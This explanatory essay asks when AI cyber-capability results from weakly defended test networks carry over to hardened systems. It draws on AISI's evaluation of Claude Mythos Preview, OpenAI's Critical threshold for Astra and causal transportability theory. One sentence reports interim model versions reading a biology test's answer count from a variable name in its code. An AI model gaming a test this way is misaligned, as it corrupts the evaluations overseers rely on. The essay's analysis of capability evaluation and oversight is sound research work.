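# When dangerous capability results on easy targets apply to hardened ones

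## What is being claimed when a result on easy targets is applied to hard ones?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into a computer network. AI companies and government institutes run these tests, mostly on targets that are easier to attack than the systems whose safety matters most. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model took over a simulated company network from start to finish in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

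AISI's reasons were that its test networks had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often run, and that the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The result is surely some evidence about networks that do have these defenses, since two years earlier the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks. But it is unclear how strong that evidence is, or what AISI would have had to measure to make it stronger. When does a result on easy targets support a conclusion about hard ones? And when it doesn't, which further data would?

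### How the tests work

AISI tests models in two formats. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. In a cyber range, it must chain dozens of steps across several machines on a simulated network, as a real intruder would. The testers choose the targets, the tools and the budget, which is measured in tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges and expects that models would have done better with a larger budget.

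Testers usually want to know the most that a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability against pass marks fixed in advance. Cases that need more evidence get "deep dives", such as expert attacks or outside evaluations. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best supporting software it has. Even so, it regards any one result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

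OpenAI uses that phrase to mean that better prompting and tooling could get more out of the same model on the same kind of task, and makes no claim about harder targets. A score on an undefended network can understate what the model could do there and still overstate what it would do against a staffed security team. These two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

### What makes a target hard

A target is the system, organisation or person that an attacker goes after. Soft targets have few or weak defences. For example, they may have unpatched software, no monitoring or untrained staff. Hardened targets have defences that someone has deliberately strengthened. Hardness is a set of separate features rather than a single scale, and each feature hinders the attacker at a different point.

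- Patching closes known flaws, so the attacker has to find one that nobody has fixed.
- Access control limits what a stolen account can do.
- Network separation keeps an intruder in one part of the network from reaching the rest.
- Monitoring records activity and raises alarms, which makes noisy methods risky.
- Human response means that somebody acts on the alarm, perhaps while the attack is still under way.
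- Staff training matters for attacks that go through people.

Which of two networks is harder to attack can depend on the attacker. Suppose one network has every update installed but nobody monitoring it, and the other runs old software but has a team monitoring it around the clock. An attacker who is good at finding unknown flaws but easy to detect will have more trouble with the second network, while one who relies on known flaws but is hard to detect will have more trouble with the first.

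To fill the gap it described, AISI plans ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software that watches individual machines) and real-time incident response. All three concern noticing an intruder and reacting. If a model beat such a range by exploiting old, unpatched software, that would be good evidence about the risk to a closely monitored company with old software, but it would not show whether the model could breach a company with no known flaws left to exploit.

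### The quantity wanted

The manager of a hardened network wants to know how often a particular model, with a particular budget and set of tools, would succeed if someone used it to attack networks like theirs. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, this is $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of the outcome $y$ when someone makes $x$ happen. Here $x$ is an attack by that model with that budget and those tools, and $y$ is success, which the tester has to define (as retrieving a flag, say, or controlling the whole network).

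The "do" matters because the ordinary conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$ is the share of successes among attacks that happen to use the model, and that share depends on which victims attackers pick. If they pick weak ones, it could be high even for a model that was useless against most networks. In a test, the tester picks the targets, so the result depends on the tester's choice instead of the attackers'.

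So the rate depends on which targets count. The tested population is the set of targets that the evaluated ones represent, and the population of interest is the set that the conclusion is about. The evaluation estimates $P(y \mid do(x))$ for the tested population, but the manager wants $P^{*}(y \mid do(x))$, where the asterisk marks the population of interest. Statisticians, including Degtiar and Rose (2023) in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, generally call the population of interest the "target population". That term invites confusion in a field where a target is something to break into, so it is better to keep "target" for that meaning.

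The two rates differ when the populations differ in what Degtiar and Rose call effect modifiers, features that change how much a treatment achieves. All six defences listed above could be effect modifiers. Degtiar and Rose also point out that changing the population changes the quantity being estimated, because the average is taken over a different mix of features. So there is no single success rate against hardened targets. The rate for hospitals with current software and no night shift, for example, is a different quantity from the rate for banks with current software and a night shift.

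People often claim only that a success is possible, which is much weaker than claiming a success rate. One takeover is enough to prove that it is possible on the network where it occurred. AISI's phrase "at least capable" is a claim of this sort. Three in ten is a rate, but it comes from ten attempts on a single simulated network, so it gives some idea of how consistent the model is from run to run and almost none of how success varies from one network to the next. Failures are even less informative about what is possible, because ten failed attempts would not have proved that an eleventh must fail.

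Nor is the success rate the same as added success, the amount an attacker gains by using the model. If $x_0$ stands for the same attacker working without it, the added success is

$$P^{*}(y \mid do(x)) - P^{*}(y \mid do(x_0)).$$

The success rate and the success a model adds can change differently as targets get harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group breaks into 50% of soft targets unaided and 60% with a model, and into 2% of hardened targets unaided and 8% with the model. The success rate with the model falls from 60% to 8%, but the added success falls only from 10 percentage points to 6. In relative terms, the model helps far more on the hardened targets, where it quadruples the group's chances. An evaluator who reported only success rates would conclude that hardening had nearly solved the problem. AISI's range offers a rough human comparison, an estimate that the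 whole attack would take people 20 hours, but this doesn't measure an unaided attacker's chance of success.

### Two kinds of validity

Social scientists have debated this kind of inference since the 1950s under the name external validity. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, define it as the extent to which inferences from a study's sample apply to a broader population or to other populations. They distinguish generalising, where the sample comes from the population in question, from transporting, where it comes from outside that population. When AISI concluded that the model could attack weakly defended company networks, it was generalising, or doing something close to it, since the range was not a random sample of real networks. A conclusion about well-defended companies would have required transporting, which AISI declined to do.

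Findley and colleagues think transporting is generally the harder of the two. They list six dimensions on which a study and its application can differ: mechanisms, settings, treatments, outcomes, units and time. Hardness is mainly a difference in units, which here are the targets, but cyber tests can differ from real attacks on the other dimensions too. AISI gave the model network access at the start, whereas a real attacker may have to gain it first. A criminal's budget may be larger or smaller than the tester's. Defences and models both change between the test and the attack. Causal theorists mark such differences on a graph called a selection diagram to work out whether the available data can be used to adjust for them.

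AI testers are not unusual in giving external validity little space. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals and found that roughly 65% mentioned external validity directly or indirectly, but very few had a section devoted to it. AISI's paragraph on what its ranges lack is rather good by that standard.

Construct validity is a separate matter of whether a test measures the concept it is named for, on any target at all. For *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that they mostly measure how well a model constructs exploits, the inputs or programs that turn a flaw into a break-in. A high score on them is good evidence about exploit construction, but finding the flaw and staying unnoticed after the break-in are different skills.

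Failures, like successes, may not reflect the skill a test was meant to measure. Mythos Preview did not complete another AISI range, built around industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which the model had to pick out working proteins without knowing how many there were. Some interim versions of the model worked out the number from a variable name in the test's software, which was part of the reason OpenAI retired the test.

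The two kinds of validity can fail independently. A realistic simulated intrusion into a soft network may measure intrusion skill well without showing whether the model could break into a hardened one. Using harder targets would fix that problem, but it would not help a benchmark that gives the model flaws in a heavily protected web browser and asks only for the exploits. That benchmark already uses hard targets, but it covers only one stage of an attack.

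### What the thresholds say

The distinction matters because at least one leading developer, OpenAI, has tied its decisions to claims about hardened targets. Its framework defines two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes obstacles that now limit the scale of cyberattacks. It can do this by automating whole attacks, from start to finish, on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The second route does not mention hardness. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (which use flaws the software's makers do not yet know about), from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

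At High, OpenAI requires stronger security, as well as safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. At Critical, it requires the safeguards during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate ones. The difference between "reasonably hardened" and "hardened" therefore helps determine which requirements apply. But the table of thresholds gives no list of defences for either phrase, no success rate, and no number for "many". OpenAI's paraphrases also vary a little. *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as the ability to develop zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems" or to give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions, a different pair of conditions from the one in the framework.

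The wording also mixes a model's own success with the success it adds to people's efforts. The High threshold for biological weapons explicitly measures how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, while the cyber threshold measures what the model can automate. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates anything, and calls the High threshold vague. The first objection seems right to the extent that a model could greatly raise a skilled team's success against hardened targets while scoring poorly on its own.

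Version 2 of the framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it would revise the framework, but two weeks later it was still applying the 2025 wording of Critical. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no threshold for offensive cyber capability, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that month. The commentary also calls cyber the biggest driver of change in the risk report.

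OpenAI's first use of the Critical label shows that even results from hardened targets have to be generalised to other targets. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra met the threshold. Besides benchmarks, it cited expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. This is far better evidence than a soft network could supply. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert tests that OpenAI describes covered two kinds of software. Applying their results to power grids or payment systems is still an inference from tested targets to untested ones, though it is a shorter inference than one from a soft network and probably sound for software of similar design. The tests do not show how the model would fare against an organisation with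 people watching for attacks, which the first route to Critical does not require.

### False alarm and false reassurance

An evaluator who applies an easy-target result unchanged to hardened targets risks a false alarm, concluding that a model can beat them when it cannot. The opposite error, false reassurance, tends to arise when someone treats the lack of a test on hardened targets as a failed test. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, credits AISI with having "debunked extreme fears" and cites the absence of security teams and alarms from AISI's tests. AISI gave that absence as the reason it did not know whether the model could beat hardened targets. The firm correctly adds that one cannot assume success against well-defended organisations, but one cannot assume failure either.

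OpenAI treated a similar gap the opposite way. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and it extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it covers. The company later warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of defenders. A false alarm would have imposed these burdens needlessly, but false reassurance would largely harm other people, and the harms that the framework exists to prevent start at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

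A simple rule connects the two errors. Let $p$ be the probability that the model can beat the hardened targets in question, $a$ the cost of a false alarm and $r$ the cost of false reassurance. Acting as if the danger were real has the lower expected cost when $p \cdot r > (1-p) \cdot a$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

If false reassurance is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, a 5% probability that a model can defeat hardened targets is enough to justify precautions. OpenAI published no probability on 7 August, but acting on "cannot rule out" makes sense only under a rule roughly like this. An easy-target result can therefore justify precautions even when it falls well short of showing that the model can defeat hardened targets.

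## When does causal theory permit the transfer?

An evaluator who has tested only soft targets may still need to estimate how the same attack would fare against hardened ones. Pearl and another computer scientist, Elias Bareinboim, worked out when the available data are enough to calculate this. In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2014), they complain that most of the older literature on external validity consists of "threats", or reasons why a result might not carry over. AISI's account of what its test networks lacked is a good list of threats. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted "licensing assumptions" instead, meaning conditions that would justify the transfer if they held, and a formula for carrying it out.

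### Causal models and graphs

The theory starts from a structural causal model. The model has a set of observed variables and a set of background variables, which represent every influence outside the model. Each observed variable has a function that sets its value from some of the other variables. The model also includes a probability distribution over the background variables.

Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a medical trial. If $z$ is a person's age, $x$ the treatment they take and $y$ the outcome, the functions are

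$$z = f_Z(u_Z), \qquad x = f_X(z, u_X), \qquad y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y),$$

where the $u$ terms are background variables. Age affects both whether people seek treatment and how well they do. The intervention $do(x_0)$ removes $f_X$ and sets $x$ to $x_0$ for everyone, while the other two functions stay as they were. A randomised trial does the same thing physically, by taking the choice of treatment away from the patients. $P(y \mid do(x_0))$ is the distribution of $y$ in the altered model.

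Researchers rarely know the functions themselves, but they may know which variables enter each one, and a causal graph records this. It has an arrow into each variable from every observed variable in its function, and a dashed two-headed arc between any two variables that share an unmeasured cause. *Generalizability in Causal Inference* (Cinelli and Bareinboim, 2019) describes such a graph as a partial specification of the model. Leaving out an arrow or arc is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another, and a missing arc means that the two have no hidden common cause.

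### Marking where two populations differ

Suppose researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. Pearl and Bareinboim assume the two cities share a causal graph, but not necessarily the same functions or background distributions. They add a selection node wherever the cities might differ.

Their Definition 4 applies to two structural causal models, $M$ and $M^{*}$, that share a causal graph $G$. The selection diagram $D$ contains every arrow of $G$, plus an extra arrow $S_i \to V_i$ whenever the functions $f_i$ and $f_i^{*}$, or the background distributions $P(u_i)$ and $P^{*}(u_i)$, might differ.

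Leaving out a selection node at a variable means assuming that the mechanism behind that variable is the same in both populations, so adding one is the cautious choice. But if every variable has a node, the populations have no known mechanism in common, and the experiment's result can't be transferred from one to the other. The age example has a single node, pointing at $z$. Leaving out a node at $y$ means assuming that people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

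The diagram lets researchers treat a change of city as just another observation. If $s^{*}$ stands for "this is New York", then

$$P^{*}(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x), s^{*}).$$

Under Definition 5, an effect is transportable if the diagram and three kinds of data determine it uniquely: ordinary observations and experimental results from the tested population, and ordinary observations from the new population. This means that any two models that fit the diagram and agree on all three kinds of data must also agree on the effect. The definition allows no experiments in the new population. An evaluator who can survey hospital networks but may not attack them is in roughly this position.

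### The test

Applying the definition requires a rule for reading from the diagram which variables carry information about which others. That rule is d-separation. Two variables can be related through any path of arrows between them, whichever way the arrows point, unless something blocks the path. In a chain ($a \to b \to c$) or a fork ($a \leftarrow b \to c$), holding $b$ fixed blocks the path. Where two arrows collide ($a \to b \leftarrow c$), the path starts out blocked, and holding fixed $b$ or anything it affects opens the path. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two coins. The tosses are independent, but once someone reports that at least one landed tails, seeing heads on the first proves that the second landed tails. A set of variables d-separates two others if holding the set fixed blocks every path between them, which makes the two independent given that set.

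Pearl's do-calculus, which he published in 1995, uses d-separation to rewrite expressions that contain a $do$. It has three rules, each with a condition that one checks on the graph:

- One may drop an observation that has no open path to the outcome once the intervention and the other observations are in place.
- One may replace doing with seeing when no confounding path is open.
- One may drop an action that has no causal path to the outcome.

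The age example takes three steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(y \mid do(x), s^{*}) &= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s^{*})\, P(z \mid do(x), s^{*}) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P(z \mid s^{*}) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^{*}(z).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the population by age. In the second line, $s^{*}$ drops out of the first factor because the only path from the selection node to the outcome runs through age, which is now fixed. The $do(x)$ drops out of the second factor because treatment doesn't change anyone's age. The third line only changes the notation. The result, a transport formula, combines the age-specific results of the Los Angeles trial with the ages of New Yorkers.

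Theorem 1 turns this into a general test. An effect is transportable if the rules of do-calculus can reduce it to an expression in which selection nodes appear only in terms without a $do$. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) explains why. Researchers can use data from the tested population to estimate any term without a selection node, and they can estimate any term without a $do$ by observing the new population. A term with both a selection node and a $do$ would require an experiment in the new population.

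The theorem as stated shows only that a successful reduction is sufficient. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Transportability of Causal Effects*, proved that it is also necessary for causal effects of the form $P^{*}(y \mid do(x))$. Their 2013 algorithm finds the formula if there is one, and otherwise returns the part of the diagram that makes the transfer impossible. In that case, no method can make the transfer with that diagram and those kinds of data without a further assumption.

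### One observed difference, three formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim use the two cities to show that data alone cannot determine the right formula. In each of their three examples, researchers notice that some variable $z$ has a different distribution in New York, but $z$ plays a different causal role each time.

To illustrate the contrast with invented numbers, suppose $z$ is either high or low. In the Los Angeles trial, treatment succeeds for 80% of people with high $z$ and 40% of people with low $z$. Of those treated in the trial, 30% have high $z$, so the overall success rate is 52%. In New York, 60% of all people and 75% of those who take the treatment have high $z$.

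| What $z$ is | How the cities differ | Transport formula | Success in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | People's ages | $\sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^{*}(z)$ | 64% |
| Language skill | How early people acquire it | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | 52% |
| Biological marker | How it responds to treatment | $\sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^{*}(z \mid x)$ | 70% |

If $z$ is age, the right method is to reweight the age-specific results by New York's ages.

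Suppose $z$ is language skill, which is a proxy for age and doesn't itself affect treatment or outcome. Neither study recorded age. If the two cities have the same mix of ages but New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error. But if the difference in skill reflects a difference in age, using the result unchanged could be badly wrong. Researchers can't tell which is the case from records of skill, treatment and outcome. They also can't assume that people with equal skill respond equally in both cities, since a New Yorker may be much younger than an Angeleno with the same skill.

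When the treatment changes the marker and the marker affects the disease, the right weights are the probabilities of each marker level under treatment in New York, $P^{*}(z \mid do(x))$. Researchers can estimate these by observing people there who take the treatment, provided that nothing hidden affects both the treatment and the marker. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the same problem can arise in one place over time. For example, once researchers find that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers start selling products that lower it, and the population then differs from the one in an older trial.

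### The diagram for an attack

For an attack, $x$ is again the AI model with its budget and tools, and $y$ is whether it compromises the target. Let $z$ be the target's configuration, including its patching and whether it has monitoring, and let $w$ be whether the defenders detect the attack. The attacker and the configuration each directly affect both detection and compromise, so $x$ and $z$ each have arrows to $w$ and $y$. There is also an arrow from $w$ to $y$, because defenders who detect an intruder can remove them. The graph can't contain loops, so $w$ has to mean detection by some early point in the attack. Otherwise a completed compromise could itself trigger detection, which would add an arrow from $y$ back to $w$.

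In real attacks there would also be an arrow from $z$ to $x$, because attackers choose their victims, but in a test the tester makes that choice, which removes the arrow. For the same reason, a selection node at $x$ is harmless. Hospitals may face many more AI-assisted attacks than the companies that a test represents. This greatly affects how many hospitals are compromised, but it does not affect how often such an attack succeeds.

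$x$ has to stand for the same treatment in both populations. If criminals give the AI model better tools than the tester did, they are applying a different treatment under the same name. Bareinboim and Pearl mention a similar problem in medicine, where "exercise at least 15 minutes a day" covers many different regimes.

### When configurations differ

In the first case, the tested population and the population of interest differ only in their mix of configurations. The selection node points at $z$, and every path from it to $y$ runs through $z$, so holding $z$ fixed blocks them all. This has the same structure as the age example, so the same formula applies.

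As an invented example, suppose a tester sorts targets into three groups and finds these success rates:

| Configuration | Success rate | Share of tested population | Share of hardened population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched, unmonitored | 80% | 70% | 5% |
| Patched, unmonitored | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Patched, monitored | 10% | 5% | 70% |

The success rate in the tested population is

$$0.70 \times 80\% + 0.25 \times 40\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 66.5\%,$$

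while in the hardened population it is

$$0.05 \times 80\% + 0.25 \times 40\% + 0.70 \times 10\% = 21\%.$$

The tester could calculate the second figure without attacking any targets in the hardened population. The calculation required only the success rate for each group and an inventory of the configurations in that population. If an evaluation report gives only the overall rate of 66.5%, nobody else can do this calculation.

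The new estimate is statistically weak because 70% of its weight falls on the group that made up only 5% of the tests. If the tester attacked 200 targets, only ten were patched and monitored, and the 10% rate comes from a single success. A 95% confidence interval for one success in ten runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Even if the other two rates were known perfectly, the success rate in the hardened population could plausibly be anything from 14% to 45%. The same uncertainty barely changes the 66.5%. If a group had no tests at all, the formula would be missing that group's success rate, which could only come from further assumptions or data.

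The choice of $z$ also matters. A security certificate is more like language skill than like age, because it tends to accompany good defences but does not itself stop attacks. In one population the holders might be large firms that sought it voluntarily, and in another they might be small suppliers whose customers insisted on it. Success rates against certified firms in the first population would then be a poor guide to those in the second, so the tester needs to record the defences themselves.

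### When detection differs

Now suppose that the configurations match but the alarms in the population of interest work better, perhaps because staff tune them more often. The selection node points at $w$. Detection comes between attack and outcome, as the biological marker did, so the formula averages over detection rates in the population of interest. For targets with configuration $z$ it is

$$P^{*}(y \mid do(x), z) = \sum_w P(y \mid do(x), z, w)\, P^{*}(w \mid do(x), z).$$

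The configuration $z$ has to stay in the formula even though the populations do not differ in it. Both $z$ and the selection node point at $w$, so holding $w$ fixed opens a path from the node through $w$ and $z$ to the outcome. Holding $z$ fixed as well closes that path.

Another example, again with invented numbers, is networks that have monitoring but run old software. In the tests, defenders detect half the attacks. Attacks succeed 60% of the time if undetected and 18% if detected, for an overall rate of 39%. If the alarms in the population of interest catch every attack, the formula gives a success rate of 18%.

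The detection rate in the population of interest is harder to obtain than an inventory of software. Incident records overstate it because undetected attacks rarely get into the records. Attackers may also prefer to use an AI model on targets where they expect to go unnoticed. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that investigators can sometimes run a second experiment in the new population to measure only the intermediate variable. Such an experiment costs more than observation, but it works even if the treatment and the intermediate variable have a hidden common cause. In this setting, the experiment would be an exercise that measured whether defenders noticed an attack, without letting the attack finish.

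If the populations differ in both configuration and detection, the two corrections combine:

$$P^{*}(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P^{*}(z) \sum_w P^{*}(w \mid do(x), z)\, P(y \mid do(x), z, w).$$

The formula also doesn't require measuring a firm's budget or regulator if they affect the outcome only through $z$ and $w$, even though both may strongly influence the firm's configuration. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula for a much more complicated diagram and find that two of its variables don't need to be measured in either population.

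### A hidden cause of both detection and outcome

The correction for detection fails if something unmeasured affects both detection and outcome. The quality of the security team is an obvious candidate, since a strong team notices more attacks and also responds to them better.

Suppose that half the teams in each population are strong and half are weak. In the tests, strong teams detect 80% of attacks and weak teams detect 20%. Undetected attacks succeed 60% of the time against either kind of team. Detected attacks succeed 10% of the time against strong teams and 50% of the time against weak ones. These figures reproduce the results above. Strong teams made four in five of the detections, so the success rate for detected attacks is $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 18\%$.

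In the population of interest, the alarms catch every attack, whether the team on duty is strong or weak. Half of the detected attacks therefore meet a weak team, and the true success rate is $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 30\%$. The formula still gives 18%, which understates the risk. The error arises because detection in the tests was more likely when a strong team was on duty, while better alarms increase detection without improving the teams.

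On the diagram, arrows from the selection node and team quality both point to $w$, which makes $w$ a collider. As in the two-coin example, holding $w$ fixed connects the selection node to team quality, and through it to the outcome. The tester could not detect this problem from data on $x$, $z$, $w$ and $y$. If the tester also measured team quality, holding it fixed would block the path and restore the transfer, though the tester would have to average over one more variable.

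### When the outcome mechanism itself differs

A selection node at $y$ means that the same attack could turn out differently even with the same configuration and the same detection. For example, responders in the population of interest might isolate infected machines within minutes, while those in the test took hours. Because the node points directly at the outcome, there is no variable in between to hold fixed, and learning the success rate requires outcome data from the population of interest.

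If no hidden factor affects both the attacker's choice and the outcome, records of real attacks on hardened targets are enough to estimate the effect of that choice, because $P^{*}(y \mid do(x))$ then equals $P^{*}(y \mid x)$. If attackers choose based on the target's configuration, the equality holds within each configuration. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect "trivially transportable" when it can be estimated this way, without the original experiment.

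Attackers, however, choose their tools and victims, often based on things researchers cannot see. The simplest diagram that rules out transfer altogether has a selection node at $y$ and a hidden common cause of $x$ and $y$. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this with two models that agree on all the permitted data but disagree on the effect. Their proof uses abstract binary variables, but the same argument applies to attacks. Suppose half of all targets have some hidden feature, and criminals use the AI model on exactly those targets and other tools on the rest. In the population of interest, every recorded attack succeeds. One explanation is that every attack there succeeds whatever the tool. Another is that the AI model works only on targets with the feature and the other tools only on targets without it, so criminals always pick the tool that works. Both explanations fit the records and the test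 results from the other population. Only an experiment in the population of interest could distinguish them. If someone used the AI model on every target there, it would succeed every time under the first explanation and half the time under the second.

AISI's ranges are a case of this kind. They had no active defenders, so detection could not change the outcome, and the arrow from $w$ to $y$ was in effect missing. For a structural difference like this, Bareinboim and Pearl start from the new population's graph and add a selection node at each variable whose function differs, which here is $y$. The theory therefore supports AISI's view that its results could not give a success rate against well-defended systems, although weaker assumptions might still yield bounds on that rate.

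### The demand for causal knowledge

The main objection to this approach is that few evaluators have the knowledge it requires. They would have to say whether each variable in the diagram has the same mechanism in a test network as in, say, a bank. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this is more demanding than drawing an ordinary causal graph. It is particularly hard in security, where organisations have good reason not to publish how they respond to intruders.

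Statisticians raised the objection with Bareinboim in 2012 in *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. "You never know the graph," wrote one commenter, who thought that even experts could exclude only a small share of the possible graphs. Another asked how much the conclusions would change if somebody added a single arrow. Bareinboim replied that complete ignorance is the easiest case to draw, because a researcher can connect every variable to every other, but no conclusions follow from such a graph.

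Pearl and Bareinboim later made this reply more sharply in their *Note on "Generalizability of Study Results"* (2019), arguing that nobody can dismiss their conclusions by saying "I do not have the knowledge to specify the DAG" (directed acyclic graph, or causal graph). If their analysis shows that an assumption is necessary, any other method needs it too, unless that method substitutes a different one. Researchers who draw no diagram still make assumptions, but others cannot inspect those assumptions. The 2014 article remarks that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

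The reply is logically right. Applying the 66.5% unchanged to hardened networks assumes that no difference between the populations affects the outcome, and adjusting only for patching and monitoring assumes that no other difference does. A diagram makes it possible to argue about these assumptions one by one with people who know how security teams work.

But the reply doesn't give evaluators the knowledge they lack, and an evaluator who honestly diagrams a hardened network may well have to include a selection node at $y$. The test also ignores the size of a difference, so a slight difference in how quickly teams respond blocks the transfer even if the resulting error would be a percentage point or two. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis, because they let every variable modify the effect of every other. They add that further assumptions, such as monotonic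 relationships, would permit more transfers.

Gelman, by contrast, holds that results from one population can always inform an estimate for a related one, and that the question is how much. A hierarchical model estimates how much effects vary between groups, and the less they vary, the more it pulls the estimate for a new group towards the average. This approach is attractive when there are results from many varied sites. But if every site so far has been soft, the variation among them is a poor guide to how far a hardened one will differ. Bareinboim asked for a demonstration on the language-skill example, where the difficulty is knowing whether to adjust at all. Gelman answered that he finds live applications more convincing than toy examples.

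Few people who study AI systems have tried the method. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that research on the inner workings of AI models has largely not adopted such tools. In the neighbouring field of software engineering, *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) applies them to simulated programmers, whose experience affects how much AI assistance helps them find defects.

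One obstacle is that the formulas combine data from different studies, which must use the same terms to mean the same things. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that two studies may seem to connect because they share a term, even though they measure different things. For example, "monitored" could mean one program on one machine in a test network, but a department of forty people in a bank. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) points out that the standard theory assumes both populations have the same variables and graph, and that an intervention means the same thing in each.

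Philosophers have also worried that anyone who knew enough about the new population to justify a transfer might no longer need the original experiment. Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi generalises it into an "extrapolator's bind", in which the supporting evidence could displace the experiment it was meant to support. Marcellesi replies in *External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?* that the demand to break the circle is misplaced, at least for inferences meant only to predict.

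Whether data from hardened targets make the soft-target result unnecessary depends on how the two populations differ. If they differ only in configuration, the evaluator still relies mostly on the soft-target result, because an inventory of configurations contains no information about how often attacks succeed. Detection rates are more informative, but they don't show what happens to undetected attacks. If the outcome mechanism differs, the evaluator needs outcomes from hardened targets, and with enough of them can estimate the success rate without the soft-target result.

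## What can be inferred if nothing as hard was ever tested?

The transport formula needs a success rate for every kind of target in the population of interest, and testers often lack one for the kind that matters most. The condition they fail to meet is called overlap, or positivity of selection. Degtiar and Rose write it as

$$P(X = x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(S = 1 \mid X = x) > 0,$$

where $X$ stands for the effect modifiers and $S = 1$ means that a unit is in the study. In other words, every kind of target in the population of interest must have had some chance of entering the test. Only features that change the effect count. A cancer trial with no African American patients violates the condition if race modifies the treatment's effect, but not otherwise. Similarly, a tester who never attacks a hospital loses nothing if hospitals are as easy to break into as other organisations with the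 same defences.

### Reweighting without overlap

Reweighting gives each test result more weight the rarer its group was in the tests. In the earlier invented example, each result from a patched and monitored network had a weight of 0.70/0.05, or 14. If those networks had made up only 1% of the tests, the weight would have been 70, and one lucky attack could have changed the estimate a lot. If the tests had included none of them, there would have been no results to reweight.

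Suppose the tester attacked no monitored networks at all. The other two success rates are still 80% for unpatched networks and 40% for patched ones. If $q$ is the unknown rate for patched and monitored networks, the rate in the hardened population is

$$0.05 \times 80\% + 0.25 \times 40\% + 0.70\,q = 14\% + 0.70\,q.$$

Since $q$ can be anything from 0% to 100%, the answer lies between 14% and 84%. The range is 70 percentage points wide because 70% of hardened networks belong to the untested group. Attacking another thousand unmonitored networks would make the 80% and 40% estimates more precise but would not narrow the range.

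An analyst can easily hide this problem by accident by dropping the missing group and rescaling the other weights to add up to one, which gives 14/0.30, or about 47%. Doing so assumes that monitored networks are as easy to break into as the average unmonitored one, and easier than patched networks without monitoring.

The lower limit of 14% doesn't depend on any assumption about monitored networks, so a manager who would take precautions at 10% can take them now. Showing that the risk is below 25% would require an assumption about $q$.

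### Monotonicity

The mildest such assumption, monotonicity, is that adding a defence never raises the attacker's chance of success. If this holds for monitoring, $q$ is at most 40%, and the hardened rate lies between 14% and 42%.

This is plausible for most defences, but not all. Monitoring software often has wide permissions on many machines, so a flaw in it can give an attacker a way in that an unmonitored network doesn't have. Staff who trust the alarms may also become careless.

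A more common problem is that the tester compares different networks, while the assumption is about adding a defence to the same network. Organisations with monitoring tend to be large, so they have more machines and user accounts to attack. Even if monitoring makes every one of them harder to break into, they could still be easier to break into than small firms without it. The 40% is a safe upper bound only if the monitored and unmonitored networks are otherwise similar.

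### Ruling out a danger from failures on easy targets

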